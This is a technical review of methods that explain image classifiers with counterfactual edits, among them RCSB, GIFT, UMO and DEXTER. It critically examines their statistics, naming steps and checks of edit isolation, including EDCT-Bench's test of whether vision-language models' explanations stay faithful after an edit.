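Even a visible edit can be hard to interpret if it is spread over the whole picture. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earlier method that turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, and changed the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright notice. The paper's method, RCSB, changes only one chosen region and uses no text. Unlike *V-CECE*, which inpaints a named object, it uses the classifier's gradient to determine what to draw there.

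RCSB uses a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model that learns to go directly from one kind of picture to another. In this case it goes from pictures with a missing region to complete ones. The surroundings stay intact throughout, so the classifier always receives a partly normal picture and its gradients should be more useful. Noise inside the region still causes trouble. Sobieski and colleagues measured how much each of four corrections helped when they turned zebras into sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses:

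| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient used directly | 46.4 |
| Gradient from an estimate of the clean picture | 27.5 |
| Gradient also smoothed across steps | 23.1 |
| Gradient also divided by its initial length | 20.2 |
| Starting from the partly noised original region | 16.1 |

The user can draw the region by hand or let the program choose it. To choose it automatically, the program uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. It then divides the picture into small squares, adds up the contributions in each, and adds squares to the region, highest total first, until they cover a set share of the picture.

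The next table compares the methods on edits from zebra to sorrel and from sorrel to zebra. The sFID score corrects for pixels that a method left unchanged.

| Method | Success rate (%) | sFID | S³ | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (ℓ2) | 81.0 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| LDCE, class-conditional | 88.0 | 107.2 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| LDCE, text | 81.0 | 107.2 | 0.71 | −0.21 |
| DVCE | 57.8 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 |
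| RCSB, 10% of the picture | 94.7 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| RCSB, 30% of the picture | 99.7 | 20.4 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The figures for ACE and LDCE are identical to those that Schrodi and colleagues had already published from a small test. If Sobieski and colleagues used more photographs for RCSB, that alone would lower its sFID. The success rates and COUT scores don't have this problem, and RCSB's lead in COUT is large.

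Its success when editing only 10% of the picture is surprising. If a zebra fills a third of the photograph, most of its stripes must remain, yet the classifier usually labels the result a sorrel. The classifier may rely mainly on the head, which would be useful to know. But the edit could also have added a pattern that strongly affects the classifier and that a viewer wouldn't notice. A high success rate is consistent with either explanation.

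Sobieski and colleagues write that when the rest of the picture is fixed, the new label certainly depends on the changed region. This is true of the region, but not of any particular feature in it. If the edit changes a bird's beak, eye and crest together, the viewer still has to guess which one mattered. Choosing the region from the classifier's current decision can also exclude edits that would change the label. Turning a rhinoceros into a hippopotamus may depend on adding water in a corner that contributed nothing to the label "rhinoceros", and a narrow region around the animal would leave that corner out.

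### What the filters remove

Every method here restricts the changes that the classifier's gradient can make, and each restriction can hide something different:

| Method | Role of text | Main restriction | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME, ACE | None | Denoising by a diffusion model | Fine textures, and features rare in the generator's training pictures |
| DVCE | None | Gradient of a robust classifier | Features that the robust classifier doesn't use |
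| LDCE, text | Target class name, used as a filter | Generator's class direction | Features that the generator doesn't associate with the name |
| DiG-IN | Caption and class name, used as a starting point | Generator's range | Anything the generator can't draw |
| RCSB | None | Chosen region | Anything outside the region |

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by a photographer's watermark, because most of the boats in its training pictures came from one website. Its gradient would push towards adding the watermark. Stable Diffusion probably doesn't associate that mark with "a photo of a boat", so LDCE would set much of the watermark's part of the gradient to zero and keep the changes that look like a hull or a sail. If those changes were enough to flip the label, the viewer would conclude that the classifier recognises boats sensibly. RCSB might do better on a photograph that already had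 the watermark, because Integrated Gradients would probably select the corner where it appears.

LDCE flipped 98.4% of labels without the filter and 83.1% with the class-conditional filter, a difference of about 1,500 pictures in the test. Some of the lost flips were surely adversarial noise, which the filter is meant to remove. Others may have depended on real features that the generator didn't recognise as part of the class. We can't tell from the success rates how many flips were of each kind, and the distinction isn't entirely clear. Jeanneret and colleagues note in the ACE paper that earlier research found meaningful changes even in adversarial noise. A pattern that people can't see may be one that the classifier also uses on ordinary photographs.

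The filters are reasonable, since an invisible change is no use as an explanation. But they favour sensible-looking edits whatever the classifier does, so such an edit is weak evidence that the classifier relies on sensible features. Running the method on a classifier with random weights would help to show how strong this effect is. With LDCE, one could also raise the angle threshold in stages and examine the pictures whose labels flip only when the filter is loose. If the same odd mark kept appearing in them, it would be worth adding that mark to ordinary photographs and checking whether their labels changed.

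## Finding the change first and naming it afterwards

Gradient-based methods produce pairs of pictures, and the viewer has to work out what changed. A captioning model or a language model can do this instead, and can look for what many pairs have in common. This approach first finds pictures that change the classifier's output and then names the change, whereas some other methods start from a list of concepts.

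Finding the change first is the better choice when nobody can write a good list of hypotheses beforehand. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) gives an example from driving. An earlier research group had trained a classifier to judge whether a car can turn right, and had deliberately labelled every training picture with a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right". GPT-4's list of hypotheses did not mention vehicles on the left, understandably, since they have little to do with turning right. People who studied photographs along with the classifier's answers didn't suggest them either. Of the people who saw counterfactual pairs, 65% noticed the effect of vehicles on the left.

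A fluent caption can describe the wrong difference. For one pair from this classifier, the caption mentioned more vehicles in the left lane, but also a vehicle of a different type, a change of lighting and a slightly brighter building. Any of these would make a plausible explanation, and the caption can't show which one the classifier responded to. Sammani and Deligiannis, in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, make a related criticism that models trained on human-written explanations learn to give the reasons annotators want. A description is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own test.

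### Describing the classifier's mistakes

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, look for kinds of picture that a classifier gets wrong unusually often. Their method is black-box and works as follows:

1. Imagen, a text-to-image model, generates pictures from a class name, as in "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the base rate.
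2. Flamingo, a vision-language model, describes the misclassified pictures in a few short sentences.
3. Imagen generates new pictures from each description, and the program counts the errors again.
4. The program tries each sentence separately, then drops adjectives, to find a shorter description that causes about as many errors.

A description $z$ of pictures with the true label $y$ counts as a discovery if

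$$P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid z,y\big)>P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid y\big)$$

The comparison with the base rate matters because a description can fit every misclassified picture and still have nothing to do with the errors. For example, most of the misclassified flies might be in focus, but so might most of the correctly classified ones.

Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on three ImageNet classes chosen at random and picked one wrong label for each class to investigate. They ignored confusions between closely related classes, such as crayfish and lobsters.

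| Class | Added description | Any error, before and after (%) | Wrong label investigated | That error, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | 0.11, 0.64 | Snow leopard | 0.00022, 0.0032 |
| Fly | It is on a flower | 0.48, 4.11 | Bee | 0.0014, 0.72 |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | 0.93, 6.31 | Chain-link fence | 0.00047, 1.73 |

The flower made the bee error 497 times more likely, and the net made the fence error 3,721 times more likely. These ratios are reliable for Imagen's pictures because Wiles and colleagues kept generating until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind, and a count of 20 is uncertain by only about a fifth. For the plain crayfish, this took 4.3 million pictures. But the ratios are so large mainly because the classifier rarely made these errors without the flower or the net. Even with the flower, it mistook fewer than 1% of flies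 for bees.

Imagen's pictures are also much easier to classify than real photographs. The classifier misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's test set, but less than 1% of the generated pictures of each. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces unusually typical examples. They also found that it produces the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is higher than the bee error's rate of 0.72%. Some of the misclassified flies may therefore have been bees.

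They therefore repeated the test with other sources, using 30 pictures for each description. With DALL·E 2, adding a flower to the prompt raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from none to nine. With photographs from Google Image Search, two flies were labelled "bee" when flowers were present and none when they were not. Four crayfish were labelled "chain-link fence" when they were in nets and none when they were not. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures extend to real photographs. That is probably right for the nets, but the evidence is weak. If flowers made no difference, two errors among 60 photographs would both fall in the flower group about one time in four. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would fall in the net group about one time in 18. A few hundred photographs of each kind would have been enough to settle the question.

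The search can also miss a better explanation, because it mostly tests the kinds of pictures the generator produces often. When Wiles and colleagues wrote a caption themselves that put the Persian cats in snow, the classifier chose "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with a green background, and its overall error rate rose to 8.15%. The random search was unlikely to find this, because Imagen seldom generates a cat in snow unless the caption mentions snow. The search can also test some features far more often than they occur in nature. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real ones.

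A larger test started from captions of 7,500 difficult photographs and collected 12,332 generated pictures that the ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, got 78% of them wrong too. Models trained on much more data got 39% to 53% of them wrong. Some of these shared failures probably come from weaknesses common to the models' training data. But every good classifier should also "fail" on a picture that shows the wrong object, so shared failures don't prove that the labels were right.

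### Learning one edit for many pictures

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) uses the classifier's gradient to find an edit that changes the classifier's answer on many pictures at once. The method, UMO, comes from the group that developed ZOOM, but unlike ZOOM it doesn't require the user to supply attributes before the search.

UMO adds the same vector $\Delta s$ to the internal settings of every picture that StyleGAN generates, and adjusts the vector to minimise

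$$L_{\text{target}}+10\,L_{\text{CLIP}}+100\,L_{\text{SSIM}}+\|\Delta s\|_1$$

The first term is small when the edit reverses the classifier's answer. As in ZOOM, two further terms preserve the picture's true class (here judged by CLIP) and its structure, and the last term keeps the edit small. UMO learns several vectors at once. For each picture, it updates only the vector that already fools the classifier best, so different vectors come to represent different weaknesses. UMO then repeats the search with a diffusion model, training a small network to produce the edit.

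The CLIP term also penalises edits that exploit a weakness CLIP shares with the classifier, because those edits change CLIP's prediction too. UMO is therefore best at finding weaknesses that CLIP doesn't have.

To name an edit, UMO encodes the original and edited pictures with CLIP and subtracts one vector from the other to get $\Delta h$. As ZOOM does, it gets a direction $\Delta t_a$ for each attribute $a$ from a pair of phrases. The attribute's score is the average match:

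$$S(a)=\mathbb{E}\,\langle\Delta h,\Delta t_a\rangle$$

The candidate attributes usually come from GPT-4. So although the search is open, the answer still has to come from a list.

Wang and colleagues tested UMO on three classifiers with planted faults, using 1,000 edited pairs for each. It ranked "smiling" first for a gender classifier trained mostly on smiling men and unsmiling women, and "lipstick" first for an eyeglasses classifier with a similar fault. For an age classifier trained to associate a fringe with age, the fringe came second to "brown hair". Wang and colleagues think brown hair is a real additional bias, because 85.82% of brown-haired faces in the source dataset are labelled "young". But most faces in that dataset are labelled young, so the figure means little without the share for all faces, which they don't give.

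On a cat-or-dog classifier, the two generators led to the same top six attributes out of 88. These were unusual eye colour (green, or a different colour in each eye), vertical pupils, dark fur, pointed ears, long whiskers and a collar. ZOOM had also found the first four. The match is far too close to be a coincidence, so a quirk of one generator is an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence that the naming is reliable, because both versions used CLIP and the same list of words. Most of the attributes are ordinary differences between cats and dogs, which a good classifier should use. The collar is the most interesting result, and Kazimi and colleagues found the same dependence with a different editor and a different way of choosing attributes.

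A check by Wang and colleagues shows how easily the naming could go wrong. They took pairs in which the main change was lipstick and added misleading words to the list. "Lipstick" still came first with a score of 0.127, but "full lips" scored 0.111, "lip gloss" 0.102 and "bleeding lips" 0.090. If "lipstick" had been missing from the list, UMO would have named "full lips" instead, with only a slightly lower score and no warning. UMO doesn't go back to edit the attribute it has named, so no later step would catch the mistake.

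### Testing the description by editing new pictures

*GIFT* adds the missing test. It has four stages:

1. A gradient-based method makes counterfactual pairs for a sample of pictures. Zablocki and colleagues used ACE for faces and OCTET, which builds scenes out of separate objects, for street scenes and for CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes.
2. A vision-language model describes the difference between the two pictures in each pair.
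3. A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the label before and after each change, and proposes general rules.
4. An image editor adds or removes the concept in each rule across a separate set of pictures, and the program counts how often the label changes.

The third stage is necessary because a single pair fits many rules. If a red metal ball turns brown and the label flips from 1 to 0, the classifier may be detecting red things, red metal things or the absence of brown things. Other pairs can rule out some of these possibilities.

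#### How GIFT measures an effect

Editing is slow, so *GIFT* first discards rules whose concept has little connection with the label in unedited pictures. A vision-language model reports whether concept $c$ appears in each picture, and the program calculates

$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

$H(c)$ is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and $I(c;y)$ is how much knowing the label reduces that uncertainty. This filter can discard a real cause that is rare. Suppose a watermark appears on 1% of faces, the classifier labels every one of them "old", and it labels half of all faces "old". The watermark then determines the label whenever it is present, but its DI is only about 12.5%. For faces, Zablocki and colleagues tested only concepts with a DI of at least 15%.

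For the remaining rules, the main measure is the causal concept effect, or CaCE:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_c=\frac{1}{|X|}\left(\sum_{x\,\text{without}\,c}\big[f(x^{+c})-f(x)\big]+\sum_{x\,\text{with}\,c}\big[f(x)-f(x^{-c})\big]\right)$$

Here $f$ is 1 for the class of interest and 0 otherwise, $x^{+c}$ is the picture with the concept added, and $x^{-c}$ is the picture with it removed. A second measure, PNS (the probability that the concept is a necessary and sufficient cause), is the rate of flips in the direction the rule predicts. If 100 edits produce 30 flips in that direction and 3 in the opposite one, PNS is 30% and CaCE is 27%. The difference is the rate of flips that contradict the rule.

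Both measures count only changed labels, so an edit that lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as having no effect. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) extends CaCE to edits of gradually increasing strength, which makes smaller effects visible.

#### Recovering known rules

The CLEVR experiment is a strict test because the rules are known exactly. Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers to detect specific things, such as a cyan object or a yellow rubber one, and gave *GIFT* no information about what the classes meant. The language model proposed two to six rules for each classifier, and after the editing stage the correct rule ranked first for 11 of the 12. When the vision-language model described each picture in a pair separately instead of the difference between the two, the number fell to 4.

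The exception was a ResNet-34 trained to detect red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object", which had CaCE scores of 42.9% and 11.6%. Zablocki and colleagues had to combine the two by hand, which raised the score to 61.6%. A middling score can therefore indicate that a rule is partly right.

A rule's score depends partly on how easily the editor can draw the rule, so the score doesn't measure how completely the rule explains the classifier. With a perfect editor and a classifier that followed its rule perfectly, the right rule would score 100%, but the right rules that *GIFT* found scored between 24% and 72%. Rules about colours scored much higher than rules about materials, probably because CLEVR has only two materials, so most pictures contain several metal objects and the editor has to remove them all. The scores are useful for comparing rules that are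 about equally easy to draw, but a low score alone is weak evidence against a rule.

#### Faces and driving scenes

For a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", the editing stage changed the order of the hypotheses considerably. The last column is the difference between PNS and CaCE, and all the figures are percentages.

| Concept proposed for "old" | DI | CaCE | PNS | Flips against the rule |
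|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 26.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Glasses | 16.5 | 11.5 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Glasses and a receding hairline | 61.4 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Glasses and wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 65.6 | 26.8 | 28.9 | 2.1 |

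A receding hairline had the strongest connection with the label in unedited pictures but the smallest effect when the editor changed it. The scores for single concepts are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test on 200 faces. If so, changing the hairline produced 10 flips in the predicted direction and 6 in the other, which could easily be chance. Changing glasses produced 32 and 9, which is much less likely to be chance. The language model had proposed "detailed background" and "low camera angle" along with wrinkles, but those two failed earlier, with a DI of 0.2% or less.

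Zablocki and colleagues infer from the low scores that the classifier is robust and doesn't rely too much on any one attribute. They may be right, but the scores could also be low because a receding hairline and drooping eyelids are much harder to draw convincingly than glasses. Combining concepts raised the scores, which supports the idea that the classifier adds up several signs of age. But the combined edits also repaint more of the face, which could itself raise the scores, and the paper reports no control edit of the same size.

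For the driving classifier with the planted fault, the language model condensed the descriptions into 13 hypotheses. Ten of them failed the DI filter, including red traffic lights, stopped vehicles, pedestrians, a wet road and dense traffic in the middle lane. None of these had a DI above 1.4%, while the three survivors had values from 7.7% to 14.0%. Their CaCE scores were:

- **Dense traffic:** 51%
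- **Dense traffic in the left lane:** 45%
- **Dense traffic close to the car:** 27%

The second of these is the planted fault, so *GIFT* found it, but the more general rule scored higher. A developer who looked only at the top result would have read that the classifier avoids turning right in heavy traffic, which sounds sensible. Adding traffic to a street usually puts some vehicles on the left, so the two edits overlap. To separate them, one could add vehicles everywhere except on the left. If the label then stayed the same, the left lane would be the real cause. Zablocki and colleagues didn't test the middle lane this way because it had already failed the filter.

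The editing stage can reject a description that doesn't affect the label, which is a major improvement on UMO. But it can't add a rule that the language model didn't generate, choose reliably between rules whose edits overlap, or recover a feature, such as a fine texture, that the first stage filtered out. Zablocki and colleagues' claim that the editing stage ensures that explanations "remain faithful to the model's true reasoning process" is therefore too strong.

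### Writing a report without any photographs

Someone who downloads a classifier may not have its training pictures. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the classifier. It searches for words that make Stable Diffusion generate pictures the classifier strongly assigns to a class, then uses a vision-language model to describe what those pictures share.

The search for words starts from a sentence with blanks. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills each blank. On its own it would pick the most likely English words, so DEXTER puts a few adjustable vectors in front of the sentence to influence the choice. A technique called Gumbel-softmax selects one real word for each blank while still letting gradients pass through. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, the classifier scores the image, and the gradient runs back through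 the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT to the adjustable vectors, which are the only part that changes.

The gradient was very weak after passing through so many layers. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$L=-\log p_f(c\mid x)-\sum_{i}\log s_i(w_i)$$

The first term rewards pictures that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The second trains BERT to keep choosing words that worked. In it, $w_i$ is the best word found so far for blank $i$, and $s_i(w_i)$ is the probability that BERT gives that word. Because a single picture can do well by chance, DEXTER evaluates each word by its average result over all the pictures drawn with it.

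To test the prompts, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how strongly the pictures activated the class. Earlier researchers had marked the classifier's important features as "core" (part of the object) for half of the classes and "spurious" (part of its surroundings) for the other half.

| Prompt | Spurious | Core | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
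| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the second term | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

For core features, the optimised words were hardly better than the class name. They did better in the classes where the classifier depends on the surroundings, which is where an explanation is most useful. This advantage is less certain than it looks, because the scores vary widely between classes (the standard deviations in the spurious column are 31 for DEXTER and 39 for the class name) and each half has only 15 classes.

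DEXTER's results for "dog sled" agree well with those from LANCE. DEXTER examined the five most active features a ResNet-50 uses for this class, and none included a sled. LANCE had found that changing the dogs' breed was enough to lose the label. The two methods share little beyond their use of Stable Diffusion, so their agreement makes it more likely that this class depends heavily on things other than the sled.

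DEXTER's words also helped repair classifiers. In one task, a classifier had to tell water birds from land birds, but most of the water birds in its training pictures were on water. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words and CLIP to find the unusual pictures, then retrained the classifier to do well on them. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. In a similar task with hair colour, it was 91.3% compared with 47.7%. Methods that look for the groups in the training data do about as well. DEXTER found its words without any data, although the retraining needed the pictures.

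The written reports are harder to evaluate. For each class, DEXTER generates 50 pictures, GPT-4o mini captions them, and a second copy of the model turns the captions into a report. Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on two classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on a balanced set of faces, and the other on a set in which age correlated with gender. People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, and a language model rated them 4.5. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports the same system wrote from the training pictures.

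None of these numbers shows that the reports describe the classifier. The human raters already knew which dataset was biased, so a report that matched their expectations would seem accurate. Two reports that the same system writes about young faces are bound to be similar, and they were not compared with reports about unrelated classifiers. A better test would be to give people both reports without saying which was which, and ask them to pick the biased classifier.

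Carnemolla and colleagues have stronger evidence from another check, in which they added the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt and generated new pictures. The classifier's activation rose. This check is similar to *GIFT*'s test, but its pictures come from the same generator as the cue.

DEXTER's reliance on words also limits what it can find. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, optimises a prompt without restricting it to real words. In a study, 100 people compared how well the two methods' pictures matched the classifier's features. They preferred DEXTER's pictures for meaning and context, but DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour.

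### From single pictures to a general claim

A few pictures can be enough to suggest a rule. Zablocki and colleagues report that three counterfactual pairs were enough for *GIFT*'s language model on CLEVR, and about 20 on driving scenes. Many more are needed to confirm a rule, because a classifier that makes no errors on 30 photographs could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. A good chance of telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 photographs of each kind.

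Edits to the same photograph are more efficient, because each picture serves as its own comparison. If the face test did use 200 pictures, adding or removing forehead wrinkles produced 14 flips in the predicted direction and 1 in the other, which is convincing evidence of a small effect. A few hundred edited photographs should therefore be enough for most rules that matter in practice.

The right base rate depends on the claim. For errors, it is the error rate on pictures of the same class without the description, as in the work of Wiles and colleagues. For a report like DEXTER's, it is how often the image generator produces the feature when given a plain prompt for the class. If 40 of the 50 pictures that strongly activate "young" show men, but Stable Diffusion also produces men in 38 of 50 pictures when asked for a young adult, the result is almost no evidence of a gender bias in the classifier.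 For change captions that mention a brighter building, the base rate is how often the captioner mentions brightness in pairs where the label didn't flip.

A rule also needs testing on pictures that didn't suggest it. If 20 false rules each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Wiles and colleagues generate new pictures for each description, and *GIFT* edits a separate set, so neither tests a rule only on the pictures that suggested it. But both then choose the best of several candidates by its score on the new pictures, so the winner's score will tend to be a little too high. The safest course is to fix the wording of the rule and the editor's settings, then measure the effect again on unused photographs. Unedited photographs are best if enough of them exist, as they did when Schrodi and colleagues collected pictures of young eagles. *V-CECE*'s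 global importance score counts how often the method proposes an edit, which can't replace measuring the edit's effect.

Even a well-measured effect depends on the collection of photographs. Glasses can flip the classifier's label much more easily for a borderline face than for a child's. Glasses would therefore have a higher CaCE in a collection with many middle-aged faces than in one with mostly children and pensioners, even for the same classifier. Reporting the effect separately for borderline and confident predictions would make results from different collections easier to compare.

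## Checking that the edit changed only what it names

When Zablocki and colleagues measured how glasses affect an age classifier, their result included the effect of every change the editor made to each face, even changes the instruction didn't mention. Older people wear glasses more often, and image generators can learn this from their training pictures, so an editor told to add glasses may also deepen the lines around the eyes. If the label then changes from "young" to "old", the lines alone may have caused the change.

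Repeating the edit on more faces reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a side effect that always shifts the probability in the same direction. Suppose glasses alone would raise the classifier's probability for "old" by 0.02 on average, and the extra lines would raise it by another 0.10. If the editor always draws both, the average effect will be about 0.12, however many faces are tested.

Edit isolation is the degree to which an edit changes only the named concept. Checks range from computing an automatic score, which takes a fraction of a second, to having people look at every picture.

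### Edits that follow a stereotype

Prabhu and colleagues found side effects of this kind among LANCE's pictures. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor also changed the person's apparent gender and made the body muscular. When "people" became "athletes", the editor changed their apparent race. It sometimes added make-up in response to the word "stylish".

Raters in the user study identified these cases when asked whether each picture raised ethical concerns. They flagged about 2% of all the pictures, but 5% of the adjective edits and 3% of the subject edits. Prabhu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to bias in the image generator. They then looked through all 781 pictures for similar problems and removed eight more.

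Raters also judged separately whether every change was relevant to the edit, but their scores gave little sign of a problem. Subject edits, the type that would include changing "woman" to "lifeguard", scored 4.7 out of 5, tied for the highest of the five types. Perhaps a muscular man looked like a lifeguard to the raters.

Such edits can hide a serious fault in a classifier. If its confidence fell after the lifeguard edit, a developer might conclude that the classifier was sensitive to a person's job or clothing, when it was sensitive to gender.

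### Comparing the change with the words

The cheapest check is CLIP directional similarity. Like UMO's naming step, it asks whether the picture changed in the same direction as the words. Write $E_I$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ and $x'$ for the original and edited pictures, and $c$ and $c'$ for the old and new captions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

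$$\frac{\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x)\big)\cdot\big(E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big)}{\|E_I(x')-E_I(x)\|\;\|E_T(c')-E_T(c)\|}$$

LANCE makes several versions of each edit, reusing the original image's attention maps for a different number of steps in each, and keeps those for which this score is above a threshold. The paper prints the score as one minus the cosine, which would keep the worst matches, so the formula is probably a misprint.

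The score can favour a stereotyped edit over one that changes only what the text names. Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers, one for a lifeguard's clothing and equipment and one for looking male and muscular. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, so the change from "woman" to "lifeguard" might be $(0.8, 0.6)$ in its text space. An edit that changed only the clothing, $(1, 0)$, would score 0.8, while one that also changed the person's gender and build, $(0.8, 0.6)$, would score a perfect 1.0. The check works better for side effects unrelated to the words, such as a building that changes colour.

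The cosine also ignores the size of the change, so a barely visible edit can score as well as an obvious one.

### Asking what changed and what stayed the same

A vision-language model can check an edit more specifically by answering questions about it. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build pairs of pictures that differ as little as possible, except that one breaks a written safety policy and the other doesn't. GPT-4o wrote an instruction to remove the unsafe feature, and FLUX.1 Kontext made four versions of the edit.

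For each edit, a language model wrote about five yes-or-no questions to check what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. GPT-4o then answered them from the edited picture, and the program kept the edit only if every answer was as expected. In one example, the check rejected a picture because the editor had needlessly changed a flag's appearance.

The questions are about concrete, visible things. Helbling and colleagues avoided asking whether a picture was safe because they suspected that vision-language models judge safety poorly. Explanations need the same precaution, so the classifier under test shouldn't also judge whether the edit worked.

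The check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then looked at the rest and rejected 23% of those, so about 22 of every 100 edits remained. An edit also fails the check if the unsafe feature is still there, so the 72% doesn't measure isolation alone. Some good edits may have failed too. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, it will make at least one mistake on about 23% of perfect edits.

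Five questions can't cover a whole photograph. For the portrait with glasses, they might cover the hair, the clothes and the background but not wrinkles. Including questions about features that usually accompany the concept would help, since an image generator is most likely to add those as side effects.

*SafetyPairs* reveals another weakness of CLIP-based checks. The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, gave the two pictures in a pair unusually similar vectors, and LLaVA made more errors on the pairs with the most similar vectors. If CLIP's vectors hardly change after a small, well-isolated edit, the direction of that change may be mostly noise.

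### Testing the reasons that a model gives

Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT) is the 2025 method, from Ding and colleagues, of editing the features that a vision-language model cites as reasons for its answers. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, extended it and added a check on where each picture changed. The newer version works as follows:

1. The model under test answers a question about a photograph and then explains its answer.
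2. A language model picks out up to two visual features from the explanation and writes an edit instruction for each.
3. An image editor makes the first edit, then makes the second on the result.
4. A program checks that each change is mostly in the right place.
5. The model under test answers and explains again, and a language model judges both responses.

In one example, the model labeled a photograph "rugby", and its explanation was that the ball was oval. The editor's instruction was to replace the ball with a round soccer ball. The label was still "rugby", and the explanation still described an oval ball.

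The score for an edit is 1 if the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited scene, and 0 otherwise. The 2025 version required the output to change whenever the cited feature did, which is too strict. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car without the headlights. The 2026 version therefore allows an unchanged answer if other evidence supports it and the explanation no longer cites the missing headlights.

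The original test took its images and questions from OK-VQA, whose questions require general knowledge. Of the five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B scored lowest, at 0.435. *EDCT-Bench* has 300 image-question pairs: 160 from OK-VQA, 80 from DriveLM, which covers driving, and 60 from 3DSRBench, which covers spatial relations. The first two columns below give the share of suitable answers and explanations after one edit, and the others give the combined score.

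| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Combined, all | OK-VQA | DriveLM | 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
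| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Every model's answers matched the edited picture more often than its explanations did, so the models sometimes corrected the answer but still cited a feature that the edit had removed. Over five complete runs, Gemini's score averaged 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036. Its lead over GLM-4.6V in the table is smaller than that standard deviation, so small gaps between models mean little.

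A low score can also result from a failed edit, because the judge gets the edit instructions instead of the edited picture and is prompted to assume that the editor followed them. If the editor had left the ball oval, "rugby" would have been the correct answer, but the model would still have scored 0. The method therefore depends heavily on its check of the edits.

### Measuring change inside and outside a mask

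To check an edit, *EDCT-Bench* first uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the object named in the instruction. It uses the original picture if the edit changes or removes the object, and the edited picture if the edit adds it. It widens the outline slightly to make a mask. It then aligns the two pictures, because editors can shift the whole scene a little, and marks every pixel where the colour, edges or local structure differ noticeably. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did.

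These limits are loose. In a million-pixel picture where the object fills a tenth of the area, an edit could pass after changing just over 10,000 pixels of the object and almost 270,000 elsewhere. The glasses edit could therefore pass even if the editor also aged the whole face. The alignment step can also hide a side effect, because the model under test receives the edited picture before alignment, including any shift.

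Ding and colleagues report that a second attempt fixed about 20% of the edits that failed this check, and that they excluded the rest. They don't report how many failed, so it's hard to judge how selective the final test is. If editors fail more often on some kinds of feature, such as the direction an object faces, the test will contain fewer examples of those features.

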